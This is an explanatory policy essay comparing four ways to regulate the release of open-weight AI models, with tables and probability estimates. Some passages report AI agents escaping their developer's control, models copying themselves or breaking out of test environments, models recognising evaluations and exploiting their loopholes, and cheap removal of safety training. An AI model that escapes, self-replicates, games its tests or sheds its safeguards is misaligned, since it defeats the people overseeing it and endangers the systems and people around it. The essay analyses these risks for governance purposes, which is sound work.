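A developer can leave a voluntary agreement at any time, and a ban on publishing weights would block thousands of harmless models along with a few dangerous ones. Four designs are meant to keep most models open and hold back only the dangerous ones. They differ in who decides, on what evidence, and what happens to a model that fails.

### The same tests for open and closed models

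In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He argues for testing whether open models are more dangerous instead of assuming the answer. He does not name a tester, a threshold or a pass mark.

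Several American proposals supply some of these details. The table draws on Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

| Proposal | Who examines the model | What happens if it fails | Does it cover loss of control? |
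|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department can ask a federal judge to halt the model | Yes, if a model escapes its developer's control |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment | Not among the listed subjects |
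| Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Licensed independent auditors, every six months | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the rules | Yes, if a model takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight |

Anthropic's draft sets a high threshold for stopping a release. A judge could halt a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The attack on Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale. The "near-term" requirement would also be a problem for open weights, because the harm might come only months later, after somebody has retrained a copy.

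The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and let the developer deploy it if the government missed the deadline. That is reasonable for a hosted model, which the developer can still withdraw if the NSA later finds a danger. With open weights, a backlog at the agency could lead to a release that nobody can reverse. A better rule would let the hosted service start on time but withhold the weights until the review ends, and would allow a court to cut short an unreasonable delay.

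Tests before release would also have come too late to prevent the July attack, which began inside OpenAI. The six-monthly audits in the Great American AI Act would be more useful against such attacks, because auditors would have full access to a company's records, staff and systems regardless of what it planned to release. These measures remain proposals, and Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that it was unclear what form AI legislation would take after the November elections.

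### Tiers of access

Risk tiers allow options between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private, which a pass-fail test does not. Özcan and colleagues want government safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods with help from specialists in fields such as biology. A developer could then defend a release with a safety case, a set of precise claims about the system's safety supported by evidence and argument.

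Developers would still release most models openly. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank shares health data, or let them use it in a sandbox without access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

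Restricting downloads lowers the risk of accidental loss of control by reducing the number of independent operators, though one leaked copy could undo that benefit. If each operator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a system nobody can stop, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one does so is about 3% with 300 vetted researchers and 63% with 10,000 operators.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning, and its models have open weights. Tier 2 is for research and development, with weights that may be open or gated. Tier 3 covers systems at or near the frontier, which nobody could download publicly and which approved organisations would use under identity checks and logging. An independent body, such as a national safety institute, would grade each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record.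 The highest grade decides the tier:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_field, T_purpose and safety)

A system that is in Tier 1 on three counts and Tier 3 on the fourth therefore goes into Tier 3. Calling a powerful agent an educational tool would not lower its tier. If a developer has not shown that its model is safe, or testers have shown that its safeguards can be removed, the body can place the model one tier higher until there is better evidence.

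A separate grade for autonomy makes sense for loss of control, but it is hard to apply to model weights. On Toh and Jain's scale, a system moves towards Tier 3 if it works for long periods with authority to act, and users can turn many coding models into such systems by connecting them to tools. A grade based only on what the developer ships would miss autonomy that users add after release, but if the grade also covered what users could build, few useful agent models would stay open. Toh and Jain argue that tests of a base model reveal little about what others make from it, so counting what users could build is more consistent with their reasoning. It would also make their scheme much more restrictive than it appears from its three tiers.

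### A framework from an open-weight publisher

The Chinese developer Z.AI wrote a framework for releasing open-weight models in November 2026 with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. A developer publishes a green model, restricts or stages the release of a yellow one (for example, by hosting it while evaluating the weights), and suspends the release of a red one until a new evaluation. Hosts, download sites and defenders have to respond if a published model later turns out to be red, because the developer cannot recall it.

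To judge the risk, the developer tests what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by retraining them and compares that with what people can already obtain. It also considers where people will use the model, who might exploit it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower capability than a hosted one. They recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, which leaves a developer plenty of room to favour its own model.

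The amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them needs an outside audit and the most intensive tests, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. This saves effort on weaker models, but the standard rises as the best closed models improve. A model released in two years with the same capabilities as the prototype behind the July attack might by then be well below the frontier and receive a simplified evaluation, although it could break into servers just as well. Fixed limits could still apply to it, and the framework does adopt red lines that include loss of control.

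Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of the risks they identify because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. The worst incident on record came from a closed laboratory, which supports their position. But the missing evidence could arrive in the form of an escaped model that nobody can recall. For now, the framework gives developers a red line for loss of control but doesn't explain how open release might bring a model closer to it. It does cover two related accidents: users can unintentionally weaken safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning, and a flaw in a popular base model can spread to everything built on it.

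Z.AI followed some of this itself when it released GLM-5.3. It first gave vetted security partners controlled access, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is evidence that an open-weight publisher will delay a release, though cancelling one would be a harder test of the framework.

### A head start for defenders

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* centres on delaying the release of a model's weights. The company, which developed the open-weight Inkling models, would first let selected defenders query a model, then let vetted ones fine-tune it on the company's servers. Vetted researchers could examine its internal workings, and the public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. The developer would decide when to widen access, based on tests of the model and on how well prepared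 outsiders are. If the evidence is poor, the model would stay at its current stage, possibly for good. Thinking Machines has not yet settled what evidence should justify the next step or what should stop it.

Some simple mathematics helps with the length of the delay. Suppose selected defenders turn early access into working protection at a rate of m a year, and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of s a year. The probability density for a defender finishing at time x is m × e^(−mx), and the chance that the adversary still has no substitute by then is e^(−sx). Multiplying the two and integrating from zero to the release date t gives the chance that a given defender is ready before both the adversary and the release:

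m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

This is Proposition 5 in Commey's paper, with m, s and t in place of his μ, λ_S and τ. The table uses Commey's baseline of s = 0.95 and assumes that a defender needs six months on average (m = 2).

| Head start | Defender ready first | Adversary finds a substitute first | Neither by the release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 17% | 48% |
| 6 months | 52% | 25% | 23% |
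| 12 months | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| Weights never published | 68% | 32% | None |

Extending the head start from three months to six raises the share of defenders who are ready in time by 17 percentage points, but the next six months add only 12. Even if the developer never publishes, about a third of defenders are too late. With Kimi K3's gap of eleven days, about 6% would be ready in time, and Moonshot did not reserve those days for defenders.

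The defenders' speed matters more than extra months. Commey's baseline for m is 2.5, which raises the six-month chance to 60%. Across his range for m, from 1 to 4, that chance varies from 32% to 74%. A defender at the fast end has a 57% chance after three months, while one at the slow end never gets above 51%, however long the developer waits. In his most discouraging example, with m = 0.5 and s = 4, the chance after a full year is 11%. Commey therefore recommends tying the release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems. He would also reopen the decision if a foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply or defenders fail to deploy what they promised.

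The formula covers only the defenders whom the developer selects. If they make up half of the organisations at risk and the others make no progress, a six-month head start protects about 26% of the total. The formula also treats protection as a one-time task. GLM-5.3 could turn new Firefox fixes into exploits before users received them, so each new fix may create another short period of danger.

The calculation is different for loss of control because it can happen without an adversary. Careless operators do not look for substitutes, so s is close to zero for them, and the chance that a defender is ready after six months rises from 52% to 63%. This holds only until another developer publishes an equivalent model, which those operators could download the same day.

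A hospital can protect itself from many attackers by patching its systems, but being ready for a runaway agent also means having someone who can find and shut down its copies. Cloud companies that rent out chips should therefore be among the first to get access. Partial protection may not stop the spread. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, each copy of the larger Qwen model needed about 16 attempts to replace itself. If 52% of its targets were immune, it would need about 33 attempts, and it might still have time to make them before anyone noticed.

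The formula also leaves out what happens before and after the release date. The developer's own agents could escape during the wait, as OpenAI's did. Copies of the weights stay in circulation for years after release, and a good head start does not limit how many people run them carelessly.

### Where to set the trigger

Every design needs a way to decide which models deserve close examination. Training compute is a useful first filter because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Toh and Jain would use it only to set a minimum tier, since more efficient methods keep letting developers achieve more with the same compute.

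Several American proposals also use financial thresholds. Baker Botts describes the framework behind Anthropic's bill as covering only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, another bill would apply to systems trained with over $100 million of computing power, at companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. Revenue is fairly easy to verify, but it is a poor guide to the danger of a model that its developer gives away. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, which took over the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act, would instead base duties on what a system can do.

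Two open-weight models show how much the choice matters.

| Trigger | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.6-27B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP of training compute | Missed, according to October's estimates | Missed | Overlooks efficient models |
| Place in the global top ten | Caught at release on at least one test | Probably missed | Changes whenever competitors improve |
| Measured ability to copy itself or break out | Caught, because it broke out of a test environment | Caught, because it copied itself in 27% of runs | Someone has to test the model first |

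Measured capability is the best trigger for rules on loss of control, since it catches both models and does not change with the competition. Its weakness is partly cost, but a first screening can be cheap. Commey cites an estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that a long simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 costs about $46 at advertised prices, so ten attempts would cost less than $500 before staff and equipment. A regulator could require such a screening for every model above a low compute threshold, and full tests only for models that show a worrying ability. The screening should include a version of the model without safeguards, because safeguards can be cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite a team that removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for under $200.

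### Can a test find a tendency to escape?

Testers can measure a model's ability to copy itself by telling it to, but to measure its tendency to do so, they have to give it other work and see whether it tries. If an agent tries to get around its restrictions once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. Even if the agent never misbehaves in those 1,000 tasks, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. An agent that performs 100,000 tasks a day could still misbehave up to about 300 times a day.

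Even that calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly recognise test settings and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Results also depend on the test's conditions. The July attack began when tens of thousands of agents, some with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate. Testing one agent on a solvable problem probably wouldn't have revealed that risk.

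Thinking Machines checked for this kind of behaviour before releasing Inkling. Apollo Research, an outside tester, examined the model for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated. Outside testers found no meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models, though this doesn't show that Inkling is safe. Thinking Machines also retrained versions of Inkling to stop refusing requests and tested them on weapons and hacking, but it did not report whether these versions were more likely to escape control.

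Misuse risks are also hard to rule out. Zhang writes that even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Deeper access to a model improves the odds of finding a danger, as it did for the teams that used a model's weights and training data to find its hidden objective. But no published method can certify that a capable agent lacks a tendency to escape.

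It is safer to base a decision about releasing a model's weights on what the model can do than on how it tends to behave. Anyone with the weights can train a well-behaved model to behave badly, but will find it harder to add an ability the model never had, such as breaking into servers. Tests of how a model tends to behave are still useful when the developer hosts it, because the developer can correct the problems they reveal and keep watching for any they missed.

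### What testing costs a small developer

In the earlier example, a $2 million test added 25% to the cost of an $8 million model. The full cost may be higher, because Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's data, training, design or tools. If each repeat cost $400,000, five such changes a year would cost a developer another $2 million.

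Waiting for a review can cost a developer more than the testing itself. The sole seller in the earlier price example made $202,500 a day above running costs. If a better rival would replace its model on the same date whether or not its release was delayed, a 60-day review would cost it about $12 million in lost income. A publisher competing with eight other hosts made $8,100 a day, so it would lose about $486,000. A quick decision may therefore be worth more than a cheap test to a small closed developer, while an open-weight publisher may care more about who pays for the test.

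These costs affect large closed developers less. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Amodei's position defensible in principle, but says it also suits a developer with plenty of capital.

Exempting small companies is the simplest remedy, but it would let a dangerous model through if a small company made it. Exempting weak models and publicly funding tests of strong ones would fit the risk better. The Great American AI Act would give the government's testing centre $300 million over three years, enough for 50 tests a year at $2 million each if all the money went on tests. The earlier table of leading open-weight models lists only five releases in about a year, so publicly funded tests of the strongest ones look affordable.

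Many small companies adapt other people's models, and testing every adaptation would be a much heavier burden than testing only the original models. A thorough test of the original should cover what an attacker could achieve by retraining it. A regulator could therefore exempt ordinary fine-tuning and require a new test only when someone adds substantial abilities, such as breaking into networks.

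### The four designs compared

The ratings below are judgements. They assume that one country adopts each design while developers elsewhere remain free to publish. "Control" means protection against loss of control.

| Design | Control | Transparency | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests for open and closed models | Medium: they also cover hosted models, but can miss a rare tendency and come too late for agents inside a company | High if developers must publish the results, low if only officials see them | Medium: open and closed models face the same rule, but fixed costs weigh most on small developers |
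| Tiers of access | Medium: few people hold the strongest models, but a leak or a foreign release removes the benefit | Medium: vetted researchers keep their access and everyone else loses it | Low at the frontier, where a few firms supply the strongest models, but high below it |
| Head start for defenders | Low: careless operators eventually get the weights | High: anyone can inspect the model after the wait | High: rivals can host and adapt the model after the wait |
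| Framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI | Low: the publisher grades itself, and the framework does not examine how publication affects loss of control | Medium: most weights stay public, but nothing compels a developer to document its tests | High: models well below the frontier face only light checks |
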